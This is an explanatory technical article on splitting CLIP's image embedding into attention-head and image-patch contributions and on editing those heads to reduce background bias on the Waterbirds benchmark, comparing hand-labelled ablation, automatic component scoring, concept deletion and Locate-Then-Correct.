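# Editing and reusing CLIP through the contributions of its attention heads and image patches

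## How CLIP's image embedding splits into head and patch contributions

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining) is a family of neural networks that OpenAI introduced in 2021 for comparing images with text. Each model has an image encoder and a text encoder, which map their inputs to vectors in the same space. Training uses batches of captioned images. It raises the cosine similarity between each image and its own caption, and lowers the similarity between that image and every other caption in the batch. Cosine similarity is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. OpenAI trained its models on about 400 million image-text pairs. OpenCLIP, an open-source reimplementation, includes models trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of roughly two billion pairs.

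A trained CLIP can sort images into classes it never had labels for, which is called zero-shot classification. The user puts each class name into a template such as "An image of a {class}", runs the sentences through the text encoder, and picks the class whose text vector is most similar to the image's vector. OpenCLIP's ViT-L-14 model classifies 75.25% of images correctly this way on ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 object classes.

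CLIP's output for an image is therefore a single vector, the image embedding. In the versions of CLIP that use a vision transformer, this vector is a sum of many vectors, each from a known part of the network. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) wrote out the full sum in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*. Among other uses, they removed the terms that represent an image's background and outlined objects using the terms that belong to each part of the image.

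### The class token

A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches. ViT-L-14 cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 256 patches, each 14 pixels on a side. The model turns each patch into a vector and adds a code for the patch's position to form a token. It also adds a class token, which starts as the same learned vector for every image and ends up as the image embedding.

The tokens then go through a stack of layers, 24 in ViT-L. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) transforms each token separately. Neither block overwrites a token. Each adds its output to what was there before:

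ẑ(i, l) = z(i, l−1) + attention output of layer l at token i

z(i, l) = ẑ(i, l) + MLP output of layer l at token i

Here z(i, l) is the state of token i after layer l, and token 0 is the class token. After the last layer, the model multiplies the class token's state by a learned projection matrix P to get the image embedding, which lies in the space that images share with text. For ViT-L, the embedding has 768 entries. The model does not use the final states of the patch tokens to compute it.

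### From layers to heads and patches

Since every update is an addition, the class token's final state equals its starting state plus everything the blocks added on the way. P is linear, so it can go inside the sum:

embedding = P · z(0, 0) + Σ over layers of P · (attention output at the class token) + Σ over layers of P · (MLP output at the class token)

The attention terms split further. An attention block consists of several heads working in parallel, 16 per layer in ViT-L. For the class token, head h of layer l assigns every token i a weight α(i, l, h), with the weights adding up to 1, and then adds up the transformed tokens in those proportions. The transformation is a matrix W_VO(l, h), the product of the head's value matrix and its output matrix. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, describe the division of labour with an apple: the attention weight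 routes information from the apple's patch to the class token, and the matrix W_VO determines which information moves, for instance the redness. Putting the pieces together gives one vector for each combination of token, layer and head:

c(i, l, h) = P · α(i, l, h) · W_VO(l, h) · z(i, l−1)

ViT-L-14 has 24 layers, 16 heads per layer and 257 tokens, which makes 98,688 such vectors for a single image. All of them have 768 entries and live in the same space as CLIP's text vectors. Nobody looks at them one by one. The useful step is to add them up along some of the indices:

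head contribution of head h in layer l = Σ over i of c(i, l, h)

patch contribution of patch i = Σ over l and h of c(i, l, h)

Summing the same table of vectors over positions gives 384 head contributions, and summing it over heads and layers gives 256 patch contributions plus one for the class token. Keeping both indices shows which patches a particular head draws on.

A classification score splits in the same way. When CLIP compares one image with many class descriptions, the length of the image embedding is the same in every comparison and can't change the ranking. The ranking depends on the inner product of the embedding with each text vector (scaled to length one), which equals the sum of the inner products of all the terms with that vector. One can therefore calculate how much a given head or patch adds to the score for "dog", or to the difference between the scores for "dog" and "wolf",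 and the contributions of all the terms add up to the total.

A patch's contribution is what the heads take from the token at that patch's position. This usually resembles what the pixels there show, but the algebra doesn't guarantee it. The vector z(i, l−1) in the formula is the token at patch i's position as it enters layer l. By the late layers, that token has been through about twenty attention blocks and may hold information from anywhere in the image. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024), which automates the decomposition for other vision transformers, also points out that the token in the formula belongs to the component's input rather than to the input image.

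### Layer normalisation

The derivation so far omits a normalisation that many CLIP implementations perform on the class token's final state before applying P. They subtract the mean μ of the state's entries, divide by the entries' standard deviation σ, multiply by a learned vector γ and add a learned vector β. The division complicates the split because σ depends on all the terms at once, so dividing each term by its own standard deviation and adding the results would give a different answer.

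Gandelsman and colleagues get around this by running the image through the model first and recording μ and σ. With those two numbers fixed, normalisation is just a scaling and a shift:

LN(x) = [γ / √(σ² + ε)] · x − [μγ / √(σ² + ε) − β]

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. They fold the scaling into P and divide the shift equally among the c(i, l, h) terms, so the sum remains exact for that image. Removing a term later leaves σ at its old value, although the real network would have computed a slightly different one. This is probably harmless in most cases, because changing σ mainly stretches or shrinks the embedding, and cosine similarity ignores length.

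Each block inside the network also normalises its own input. This replaces z(i, l−1) in the formula with its normalised version but doesn't otherwise change the decomposition.

### Why later work edits the last four attention layers

A component's direct effect is the term it adds directly to the embedding. Gandelsman and colleagues tested how much a direct effect matters by mean ablation. They replaced the term with its average over the ImageNet validation set and measured how far zero-shot accuracy fell. Using the average instead of zero removes only the term's variation between images and keeps the embedding in its usual region of the space.

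They tested this on three OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-2B. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent, first for the intact model, then after replacing all MLP terms with their averages, then after doing the same to the terms that heads take from the class token itself (i = 0), and finally after replacing both.

| Model | Intact | MLP terms averaged | Class-token terms averaged | Both averaged |
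|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 70.22 | 67.04 | 69.37 | 67.32 |
| ViT-L-14 | 75.25 | 74.12 | 74.38 | 73.87 |
| ViT-H-14 | 77.95 | 76.30 | 76.89 | 76.29 |

In ViT-L, all 24 MLPs together account for little more than one percentage point. The class token's attention to itself matters about as little, so later work on patch contributions can drop the i = 0 term.

They averaged the attention layers cumulatively, starting from the first. Accuracy hardly changed until they reached the last four layers, and then it fell drastically. In ViT-L, those four layers contain 64 of the 384 heads, and these 64 carry almost everything that varies in the direct sum. Layer and head numbers start from zero in this literature, so these heads are L20.H0 to L23.H15, where L22.H8 means layer 22, head 8.

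Balasubramanian and colleagues ran the ablation in the opposite direction, from the last layer backwards, on six image encoders. The accuracy of CLIP and of DINOv2 (a model that Meta trained on images without captions) dropped to zero after the last few layers were ablated. The accuracy of four models trained on ImageNet fell much more slowly and reached zero only after more than half their layers were ablated. Concentration in the last few layers is therefore a property of only some models, including CLIP, and anyone who wants to edit a different vision transformer has to check for it.

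Researchers still use the four-layer rule for CLIP. Gentile and colleagues, for example, confined their analysis to the same four layers in 2026. However, the rule applies only to direct effects, and the MLPs and early layers appear to matter much more once their influence on later layers is counted.

### Labelling heads with TextSpan

Gandelsman and colleagues used an algorithm called TextSpan to describe in sentences what each of the 64 heads that matter contributes. They could do this because head contributions are in the same space as text embeddings. TextSpan takes one head's contributions for a large set of images and a pool of candidate descriptions. It computes the inner product of each description with each image's head contribution, then picks the description whose inner products vary most across images. It removes that description's direction from the head contributions and the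 remaining descriptions, and repeats. The procedure is much like principal component analysis, except that each direction must correspond to a description in the pool.

The pool held 3,498 sentences from ChatGPT. After seeing the first results, the researchers asked it for more examples of patterns they had noticed, such as colours and letters. To check the final results, they replaced the contribution of each of the 64 heads with its projection onto 60 descriptions chosen for that head, and replaced everything else in the embedding with its average. ViT-L still classified 72.77% of ImageNet correctly. Accuracy was lower with common English words or random directions, at every number of descriptions they tried.

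A few heads of ViT-L, with some of their top five descriptions:

| Head | Role | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| L22.H11 | Colours | "A charcoal gray color", "Image with a red color" |
| L22.H8 | Letters | "A photo with the letter V", "A photo with the letter T" |
| L21.H11 | Locations | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Cyprus" |
| L23.H10 | Counting | "Image with six subjects", "The number fifteen" |
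| L21.H4 | None evident | "An image with dogs", "A picture of a bridge", "A photo with the letter R" |

TextSpan supplies the descriptions for each head, and a person reads them and names the head's role. Several heads can share a role. L21.H0, L21.H9 and L22.H10 also have lists of colours, so removing "the colour head" would leave most of the colour heads in place. Head numbers copied from the paper may be wrong, because its main text gives the texture head as L23.H12, while the appendix lists the same five descriptions under L22.H0.

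Heads like L21.H4 are common. Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) measured this in *Pruning the Paradox*. They had ChatGPT name one concept for each late head's five descriptions, then had three language models judge whether each description fitted, counting only unanimous verdicts. In the ViT-L trained on LAION-2B, all five descriptions fitted for 32.8% of the heads (21 of 64). The share was 25% for OpenAI's ViT-L and 16.7% for its smaller ViT-B-32. Even these figures seem too high, since some of the concepts that passed are as vague as "Descriptions" or "Visual".

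Many heads lack a clear role. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that some may have no coherent property, that the pool of sentences may not include a good description of others, and that some may make sense only in combination with other heads. Another possible reason is that a single head encodes several concepts. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) argues that this happens in versions of CLIP built on ResNet, an older type of network, because they have few heads for the many concepts they learn.

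Gentile and colleagues object to the TextSpan labels themselves, which depend on the input images and describe a whole head without showing which internal feature encodes which concept. Their alternative uses no images. They factor the matrix W_VO into its singular vectors, the separate directions along which a head reads and writes, and match each direction with text. In L22.H7 of an OpenCLIP ViT-L-14, the strongest direction matched phrases about winter, such as "barren trees in winter". TextSpan's list for the same head covers winter, spring, autumn and summer. The two methods agree on the head's theme, but the singular vectors show that a head labeled with a single theme can still contain parts that one might want to edit separately.

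### Two ways to remove a head

Suppose someone wants to get rid of the letter head, L22.H8. One way is to edit the final sum:

new embedding = embedding − head contribution + average head contribution

(Leaving out the last term replaces the head's output with zero instead of its average.) The edit takes one run of the model per image, and trying another combination of heads then takes only a few vector additions. But it doesn't recompute anything inside the network. Layer 23 has already run with L22.H8's output in its input, so if a head in layer 23 picked up information about the written word, that information is still in the embedding.

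The other way is to silence the head while the model runs, which changes the input to every later layer. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) sets the chosen heads' output to the class token to zero and leaves the patch tokens' updates alone. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) multiplies a head's attention weights on the patches by 0.1 and rescales the weights so that they again add up to 1, which pushes most of the attention onto the class token. It does this for all tokens, so the patch tokens change as well. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also shifts the chosen heads' attention from the patches to the class token.

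The two ways can give very different answers about the same component. Lin and colleagues silenced each of the 144 heads of a 12-layer Chinese-language CLIP in turn and measured how well the model found images from captions. Silencing most heads in the first layers made almost no difference, but silencing L3.H11 cut mean recall from 79.9 to 77.2, one of the larger drops in the network. If this model resembles the ones that Gandelsman and colleagues tested, a head that early has almost no direct effect, so L3.H11 acts through later layers and editing the final sum would have missed its importance.

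The discrepancy can also go the other way. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024), a follow-up on individual neurons, the units inside the MLPs, compares two ablations of all the neurons in layer 9 of a ViT-B-32. When the researchers replaced the neurons' activations with averages and let the rest of the network run, ImageNet accuracy was 52.3%. When they averaged only what those neurons pass to the embedding through later attention heads, with nothing recomputed, accuracy was 29.6%. They attribute the gap to self-repair, in which later parts of the network make up for some of what was removed. Ablating a component can therefore understate what it normally contributes. The experiment also shows that CLIP's MLPs matter more than their small direct effect suggests, because the late attention heads copy information that the MLPs helped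 to produce.

If subtracting a term from the sum improves a result, the improvement comes from removing that term, because nothing else has changed. Silencing a head can also change what later layers compute, so an improvement may come from any of those layers, and the head's label is weaker evidence of the cause.

The decomposition covers only direct effects. It takes the attention weights α and the token states z as given, although earlier layers produced both, and Gandelsman and colleagues list this as a limitation of their analysis. Balasubramanian and colleagues note that a complete picture of a model would also need terms for each component's effect through each later component. They say their algorithm could in principle return these terms, but they leave that for future work.

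## Removing background heads on the Waterbirds test

TextSpan describes what a head seems to contribute, and removing the head is one way to test that description. If some heads mainly encode the location shown in a photograph, an embedding without them should depend less on an animal's surroundings. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures on which CLIP makes many mistakes because of the background.

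### The dataset and its four groups

Water is a spurious cue for recognizing ducks, because it appears in most photographs of them but doesn't define what a duck is. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds to measure how much a classifier relies on such a cue. They cut birds out of images in CUB, a collection of bird photographs labeled with species and pixel-level outlines, and pasted them onto scenes from Places, a collection of photographs sorted by type of location.

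*Just Train Twice* (2021), a paper on a training method that uses the same data, lists the categories. The waterbirds are seabirds such as albatrosses, gulls and puffins, and waterfowl such as mallards and grebes. All other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds show the ocean or a natural lake, and the land backgrounds all show forest, either bamboo or broadleaf.

The Waterbirds dataset shows waterbirds and landbirds on water or land backgrounds, which makes four groups. The bird doesn't match the background in two of them, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. The dataset has 4,795 training, 1,199 validation and 5,794 test images, according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023). In the training images, 95% of each kind of bird appear on the matching background. In the validation and test images, half of each kind appear on land and half on water.

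A classifier that ignores the bird and answers from the background alone gets 95% of the training images right but only half of the test images. Its test accuracy is 100% in the two matched groups and 0% in the two mismatched ones. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy across the four groups. With two classes, random guessing would score 50% in every group.

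Papers that use Waterbirds usually report average accuracy as well, but they compute it in different ways, so the same model can have quite different averages. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training set, so the mismatched groups count for only about 5% of the result. Other papers give equal weight to every test image or to each of the four groups.

Much of the work on Waterbirds changes how models are trained. Sagawa and colleagues, for example, trained classifiers to do well on the worst group instead of on average. Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, trained a modified CLIP that better represents where things are in an image, and found it more robust on this test. Removing heads requires no training. The CLIP models in the experiment were never trained on Waterbirds, so their errors can't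 come from its 95% rule. The errors probably come from photographs and captions on the web, where waterbirds and water often appear together. The class names may add to the errors, since "waterbird" contains the name of its usual background.

The pictures are also artificial, which is one reason why later work turned to CounterAnimal, a test made of real animal photographs.

### Choosing and removing the location heads

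Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablated the direct contributions of all heads in the last four layers that they had labelled by hand as "geolocation" or "image-location", then classified the test images zero-shot. Geolocation heads have descriptions such as "Picture taken in Cyprus", and image-location heads have descriptions of types of scene, such as "Urban subway station".

Choosing the heads requires no bird labels or Waterbirds images, but it does require a person who already knows that the background is the problem and who decides which heads count as background heads. The decision is easy for at least seven of the 64 late heads in ViT-L, whose top five descriptions all name a place or a type of scene: L20.H6, L21.H1, L21.H11, L22.H2, L22.H12, L22.H13 and L23.H3. It is harder for a head like L23.H5, whose list includes "Intertwined tree branches", "Flowing water bodies" and "A meadow".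 These aren't locations in the usual sense, but trees and water are what distinguish the two backgrounds in Waterbirds. The paper does not list the removed heads or say how many there were, so a reader can't tell how the researchers settled such cases.

Madasu and colleagues labelled five examples themselves, then had ChatGPT name the heads' roles. Doing the same here would save time, but someone would still have to decide which labels count as background.

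The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent for the three OpenCLIP models. The third column is a control in which the researchers removed ten random heads, repeated this five times and reported the best result.

| Model | Intact | Ten random heads removed, best of five | Location heads removed | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 45.6 | 52.3 | 57.5 | Landbirds on water |
| ViT-L-14 | 47.7 | 57.7 | 72.9 | Landbirds on water |
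| ViT-H-14 | 37.2 | 37.0 | 43.3 | Waterbirds on land |

All three models start with less than 50% accuracy on their worst group. Removing the background heads raises this by 25.2 percentage points for ViT-L, 11.9 for ViT-B and 6.1 for ViT-H. ViT-H, the largest model, gains the least and still gets most waterbirds on land wrong. Researchers who later re-ran the method got lower figures.

### The control with random heads

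Removing the location heads did better than removing the best of five random sets of heads in every model, by 15.2 points in ViT-L, 5.2 in ViT-B and 6.3 in ViT-H. Comparing one deliberate choice with the best of five random ones favours the control, so the labels do seem useful for choosing which heads to remove.

However, the best random draw achieves more than half of the gain in ViT-B (6.7 of 11.9 points) and 10.0 of 25.2 points in ViT-L. This seems surprising if only location heads carry the background. One explanation is that the random draws included location heads. The paper doesn't specify which layers the random heads came from. If they came from the last four layers of ViT-L, and only the seven heads listed above were location heads, a draw of ten would include at least one of them about 71% of the time. Five draws would almost certainly include such a set, and reporting the best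 result favours those sets.

If the random heads came from the whole network instead, the control is weak because it would have removed much less of the embedding than the real experiment did. Only 64 of ViT-L's 384 heads are in the last four layers, so a random draw of ten would include fewer than two of them on average. The other eight or so would have almost no direct effect on the embedding.

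A third possibility is that the model only narrowly misclassifies many images in the worst group. ViT-L classifies 47.7% of the landbirds on water correctly, so a small shift towards "landbird" could correct many of the others, whatever information the removed heads carried. The same shift would make the model misclassify some waterbirds, but the paper doesn't report results by group for the random heads, so readers can't check for this. A stronger control would remove the same number of late heads with other labels, such as colours or textures, and report the average and spread over many draws.

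### Why removing the background also causes errors

The effect of the edit on a single image is easiest to see in the margin, the score for "waterbird" minus the score for "landbird":

margin = ⟨image embedding, text vector of "waterbird" − text vector of "landbird"⟩

CLIP classifies an image as a waterbird when the margin is positive and as a landbird when it is negative. Like the scores, the margin splits into a part from each group of heads. The table uses invented numbers for two waterbirds. For simplicity, the average contribution of the location heads to the margin is 0.

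| Image | Bird heads | Location heads | Everything else | Margin before | Margin after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | +0.05 | −0.08 | +0.01 | −0.02 | +0.06 |
| Poorly visible waterbird on water | −0.03 | +0.08 | +0.01 | +0.06 | −0.02 |

In the first image, the bird heads favour the correct class, but the forest background has a larger effect and CLIP answers "landbird". Setting the location term to 0 makes the margin positive and the answer correct. In the second image, the bird is hard to make out and the bird heads favour the wrong class. CLIP's original answer is correct only because of the water background, so the edit makes it wrong.

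The edit treats both images the same way, so it can't keep the background where it helps and remove it where it misleads. Whether the edit is worthwhile depends on the images the model will be used on. In photographs like those on the web, most ducks are on water, so the background is often useful evidence and removing it may well lower accuracy.

The choice of images to average over can also tilt the classifier towards one class. If the location heads contributed +0.03 on average instead of 0, mean ablation would add 0.03 to every image's margin. CLIP would then correctly classify some waterbirds it had narrowly missed, but misclassify landbirds with margins between −0.03 and 0. Gandelsman and colleagues don't name the images they averaged over for Waterbirds. Their main text describes mean ablation, while an appendix caption describes setting the heads to zero, which could tilt the classifier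 differently.

### Accuracy in all four groups

The next table shows the accuracy of each group in per cent, before and after the removal of the location heads.

| Group | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 86.1 → 80.5 | 93.1 → 92.1 | 69.8 → 62.3 |
| Waterbirds on land | 63.5 → 81.6 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 37.2 → 43.3 |
| Landbirds on water | 45.6 → 57.5 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 71.0 → 87.9 |
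| Landbirds on land | 96.1 → 94.3 | 94.8 → 94.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 |

As in the worked example, both mismatched groups improve in ViT-B and both matched groups get worse. Among the matched groups in ViT-L, waterbirds on water lose only one point and landbirds on land stay the same.

With ViT-H, by contrast, overall accuracy on waterbirds falls slightly, from 53.5% to 52.8%, because accuracy drops by 7.5 points for waterbirds on water and rises by less than that for waterbirds on land. Accuracy on landbirds improves on both backgrounds. If the edit only removed the background, accuracy should have fallen somewhat for landbirds on land, because the forest had been helping the model classify them. A shift towards predicting "landbird", which a non-zero average can produce, would explain why it rose instead. Before the edit, ViT-H was also much less accurate on waterbirds than on landbirds, on either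 background. Removing location heads doesn't address that problem, which may be why accuracy on its worst group improves so little.

Worst-group accuracy mixes these two problems. Comparing accuracy for the same kind of bird on its matching and mismatched backgrounds isolates the effect of the background. For landbirds, removing the location heads reduces the difference from 50.5 to 36.8 points in ViT-B, from 47.1 to 22.0 in ViT-L and from 25.4 to 10.1 in ViT-H. For waterbirds, it falls from 22.6 to about zero, from 26.9 to 14.3 and from 32.6 to 19.0 in the same three models. A tilt towards one class can't account for all of this, since it would have lowered ViT-H's accuracy on waterbirds on land instead of raising it. The location heads seem to carry a good part of the background information in all three models, but they don't carry all of it, since five of the six differences are still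 10 points or more.

Overall accuracy also rises, from 73.1% to 84.2% in ViT-L and from 77.0% to 84.1% in ViT-H. These numbers are consistent with the group results if about 78% of the test birds are landbirds. The ViT-B figures, 76.7% before the edit and 83.8% after, are inconsistent with the group results. Half of each kind of bird is on each background, so the group results imply that the unedited ViT-B gets 70.9% of landbirds and 74.8% of waterbirds right. Its overall accuracy must lie between those two numbers, but 76.7% is higher than both. The 83.8% is also too high to match the group results. Recomputing both figures from the group results gives about 71.7% before the edit and 77.0% after, a gain of 5 points instead of 7.

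### Scoring components automatically

Balasubramanian and colleagues argue that assigning each head a single role is too rigid. They replace the hand labels with a score that measures how important each component, including MLPs as well as attention heads, is for a given feature. They then rank the components by this score and remove the top few.

The user describes a feature with a handful of example words. For location they used "sea", "beach", "forest", "desert", "city", "sky" and "marsh". The score for a component then takes four steps:

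1. Turn the words into vectors with CLIP's text encoder, and make the vectors orthogonal so that no direction counts twice.
2. For every image in the ImageNet validation set, measure the component's contribution along each direction.
3. Measure the whole image embedding along the same directions.
4. Compute the correlation between the two measurements across images for each direction, and average the correlations.

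A high score means that this component's contribution tends to move towards "forest" or "sea" when the full embedding does. The score can't show that the component causes the movement, because a component that merely varies with the real source would also score well.

For Waterbirds, they selected the ten components most associated with location and not with birds. Excluding components associated with birds makes sense, because replacing a component that carries both would also remove information about the bird. They then replaced each selected component's contribution with its average over Waterbirds. This avoids one source of bias, since the average comes from the same kind of pictures as the test.

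They also rebuilt the dataset, discarding backgrounds that contained birds before pasting in the labeled birds. Some of the original Places photographs had birds in them, so a picture of a landbird on a lake could also contain a duck. A model could answer "waterbird" because of the duck, and the test would count that as an error. The original dataset has wrong bird labels as well, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also reports results on a version with corrected labels.

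They ran the procedure on the same six encoders as in their layer ablation, including a CLIP ViT-B-16. Four of the encoders were trained on ImageNet, DINO without class labels and DeiT, Swin and MaxViT with them. For the five models other than CLIP, they first fitted linear maps from each component's contribution into CLIP's space so they could compare the contributions with text. The average here weights the four groups equally.

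| Model | Worst group, before → after | Average of four groups, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.7 → 74.4 | 72.7 → 79.0 |
| DINO | 80.0 → 91.1 | 90.0 → 93.8 |
| DeiT | 73.3 → 81.5 | 87.4 → 91.3 |
| Swin | 83.4 → 87.1 | 92.7 → 94.4 |
| MaxViT | 77.7 → 81.4 | 87.5 → 88.7 |
| DINOv2 | 96.7 → 97.8 | 98.3 → 98.6 |

Every model improves on both measures. CLIP improves by far the most, but it starts lowest. DINOv2 had almost no background problem to fix. Swin and MaxViT may gain little partly because they have more components. Removing ten takes out 15% of the 65 that the researchers considered in DeiT, but only 7% of the 134 in Swin and 6% of the 156 in MaxViT. The researchers also found that single components in Swin and MaxViT respond only weakly to any one feature, so removing ten probably leaves much of the background information in place. The paper doesn't explain how the models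 without a text encoder sort the birds into two classes, so the change within each row is more informative than the differences between rows.

CLIP's accuracy on the matched groups falls more than in the hand-labelled experiment, from 92.0% to 81.4% for waterbirds on water and from 94.8% to 85.7% for landbirds on land. Accuracy on the mismatched groups rises from 50.7% to 74.6% and from 53.4% to 74.4%. The edited model's accuracy therefore depends much less on whether the background matches the bird.

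CLIP gains 23.7 points here, against 11.9 for the ViT-B-16 with hand-labelled heads. The score may not explain the larger gain, because the images, the choice of average and perhaps the number of removed components also differ. A control with random components would have helped, since random heads did so well in the earlier experiment, but the paper reports none. The procedure is also only partly automatic. A person still has to name the cue, and five of the seven location words describe scenery that might appear in a Waterbirds background.

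### Deleting concepts from the whole embedding

An editor can also remove background information without knowing which head it came from. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) approximate the final image embedding as a weighted sum of a few text vectors, with no negative weights. The vectors come from a vocabulary of 15,000 common words and two-word phrases. An image of a duck in a forest might be represented by weights on "duck", "forest" and "bamboo", and an editor can then delete the words that describe the background.

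On Waterbirds, the researchers deleted "bamboo", "forest", "hiking", "rainforest" and every two-word phrase containing "forest". Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 60%, while accuracy on landbirds on land fell only from 98% to 97%. These figures look similar to those for head removal, but they come from a linear classifier trained on the embeddings. That classifier can learn the link between birds and backgrounds from the skewed training images, whereas in zero-shot CLIP the link comes from pretraining. The researchers deleted only land words and reported only the two groups on land, so the effect on landbirds on water is unknown.

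*Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a closer comparison because it uses zero-shot classification. They split the embeddings of a ViT-B-32 into 50 directions, found from the images rather than from a fixed vocabulary. They match each direction with sentences that combine a type of bird with a type of background, and delete it as a background direction if the best-matching sentences share a background but name different birds. This raises worst-group accuracy from 38.1% to 60.7%. Rebuilding the embedding from all 50 directions gives 39.0%, so nearly all of the gain comes from the deletion rather than the compression.

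Their average accuracy rises from 84.8% to 89.6%, but these figures aren't comparable with the averages above. They list 4,795 images for Waterbirds, which is the size of the training set. In that set, 95% of the birds are on matching backgrounds.

Zhao and colleagues' gain of 22.6 points in worst-group accuracy is close to what head removal achieved in ViT-L and almost twice what it achieved in ViT-B-16. The models and images differ, so the comparison doesn't establish which method is better. But Zhao and colleagues didn't split the embedding into heads, so a large gain on Waterbirds is weak evidence that the head decomposition was necessary. The decomposition's particular contribution is to show where in the network background information enters the embedding.

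## Locating biased heads automatically for background, gender and age

Gandelsman and colleagues chose background heads by reading their descriptions, and Balasubramanian and colleagues ranked components by how well they tracked words such as "forest" and "sea". Both methods required a person to name the cue first, and neither tested whether a head causes mistakes. Locate-Then-Correct (LTC), the method in *Locate then Correct* (2026), uses CLIP's mistakes to look for the heads that cause them. It then removes those heads and strengthens the heads responsible for CLIP's right answers.

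### How Locate-Then-Correct works

LTC needs images with a known class and a known cue, and it searches only those in which the two conflict. In a picture of a duck on a lake, the duck and the lake both favour "waterbird", so a correct answer doesn't reveal which of them CLIP relied on. In a picture of a duck in a forest, the duck favours "waterbird" and the forest favours "landbird". If CLIP answers "waterbird", the heads that respond to the bird must have outweighed those that respond to the forest. If it answers "landbird", the forest probably caused the error.

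The method then takes five steps:

1. Calculate how much each late head adds to the margin between the two class scores.
2. Average these contributions separately over the conflicting images that CLIP gets right and those it gets wrong.
3. Compare the two averages. Heads that stand out in the wrong answers are harmful, and heads that stand out in the right answers are class heads. Drop heads with small contributions.
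4. Mean-ablate the harmful heads.
5. Strengthen the class heads. A language model lists visual differences between the classes (webbed or clawed feet, for example), and CLIP's text encoder turns these into directions. LTC projects the class heads' contributions onto the directions and amplifies that part.

The researchers call the last step knowledge injection. Both edits change only terms of the final sum.

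The table illustrates the comparison in step 3 with invented numbers for landbirds on water. A positive number favours the correct class.

| Head | Average when CLIP is right | Average when CLIP is wrong | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.01 | −0.06 | Harmful |
| B | +0.06 | +0.01 | Class head |
| C | −0.02 | −0.02 | Neither |

Head C pushes CLIP towards the wrong class equally in both kinds of image, so it doesn't explain why CLIP fails on some of them.

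For Waterbirds, the researchers searched only the images that show a bird on the wrong background, which make up 240 of the 4,795 in the labelled set. For some models, fewer than 50 were enough. Searching all the images instead reduced ViT-B's worst-group accuracy from 73.3% to 15%, because the search mixed up background heads and class heads, and LTC then strengthened the wrong ones.

Someone still has to supply the labels. The researchers also tried having CLIP itself predict the background of each image, so that a user only needs to know what the cue is and label the birds.

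### Separating removal from strengthening

The researchers tested LTC on the same three sizes of CLIP that Gandelsman's team used and re-ran the hand-labelled ablation for comparison. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as a percentage.

| Edit | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 44.5 | 50.3 |
| Remove hand-labelled background heads | 62.3 | 61.8 | 58.7 |
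| LTC, removal only | 62.5 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| LTC, strengthening only | 67.3 | 72.9 | 69.7 |
| LTC, both | 73.3 | 74.6 | 71.3 |
| LTC, both, with predicted backgrounds | 61.8 | 75.5 | 73.7 |
| Both, on random heads | 36.9 | 15.2 | 43.1 |
| Strengthen the whole embedding | 45.6 | 45.2 | 42.8 |

In ViT-L, hand-labelled ablation reached 61.8%, a gain of 17.3 points, whereas Gandelsman and colleagues reported 72.9%, a gain of 25.2 points. The other two models ended up higher than in the original experiment, but they also started higher. ViT-H started at 50.3% instead of 37.2%, a difference of 13 points before ablation. Different prompts or different choices of heads could explain some of this. A gain of five or ten points on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that one method beats another unless the same team ran both.

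LTC's automatic search isn't clearly better than a person at choosing heads to remove. Accuracy is about the same with either method in ViT-B, slightly higher with LTC in ViT-H, and ten points higher with a person's choices in ViT-L. In ViT-L, LTC removed only one head, L23.H14, which raised accuracy by 7.3 points.

Most of LTC's gain comes from strengthening. In ViT-L, strengthening alone reaches 72.9%, and also removing the harmful head adds only 1.7 points, for a combined 74.6%. Removal adds 6.0 points in ViT-B and 1.6 in ViT-H.

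The decomposition still matters, because strengthening works only when it is applied to the right heads. The last row of the table shows what happens when the same visual differences as in LTC are amplified in the whole embedding. ViT-L stays at 45.2%, almost where it started, and the other two models get worse. This is probably because features such as webbed feet usually appear in photographs together with water, so the background heads also contribute along these directions, and amplifying the whole embedding amplifies their contributions too.

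In all three models, applying both edits to random heads is much worse than making no edits, and ViT-L falls to 15.2%. So the choice of heads matters when the edits are combined. The result doesn't show the effect of only removing random heads, a control that did surprisingly well in the original Waterbirds experiment.

Other methods reach similar accuracy without analyzing heads. Ortho-Cali, which adjusts CLIP's text vectors so that prompts with different backgrounds give the same result, reaches 73.3% in ViT-L but only 18.1% in ViT-H, so it is much less reliable. The researchers claim a gain of more than 50% in worst-group accuracy over methods that need no training, but LTC beats the best such method for each model by 5.2 points in ViT-B, 1.3 in ViT-L and 10.6 in ViT-H.

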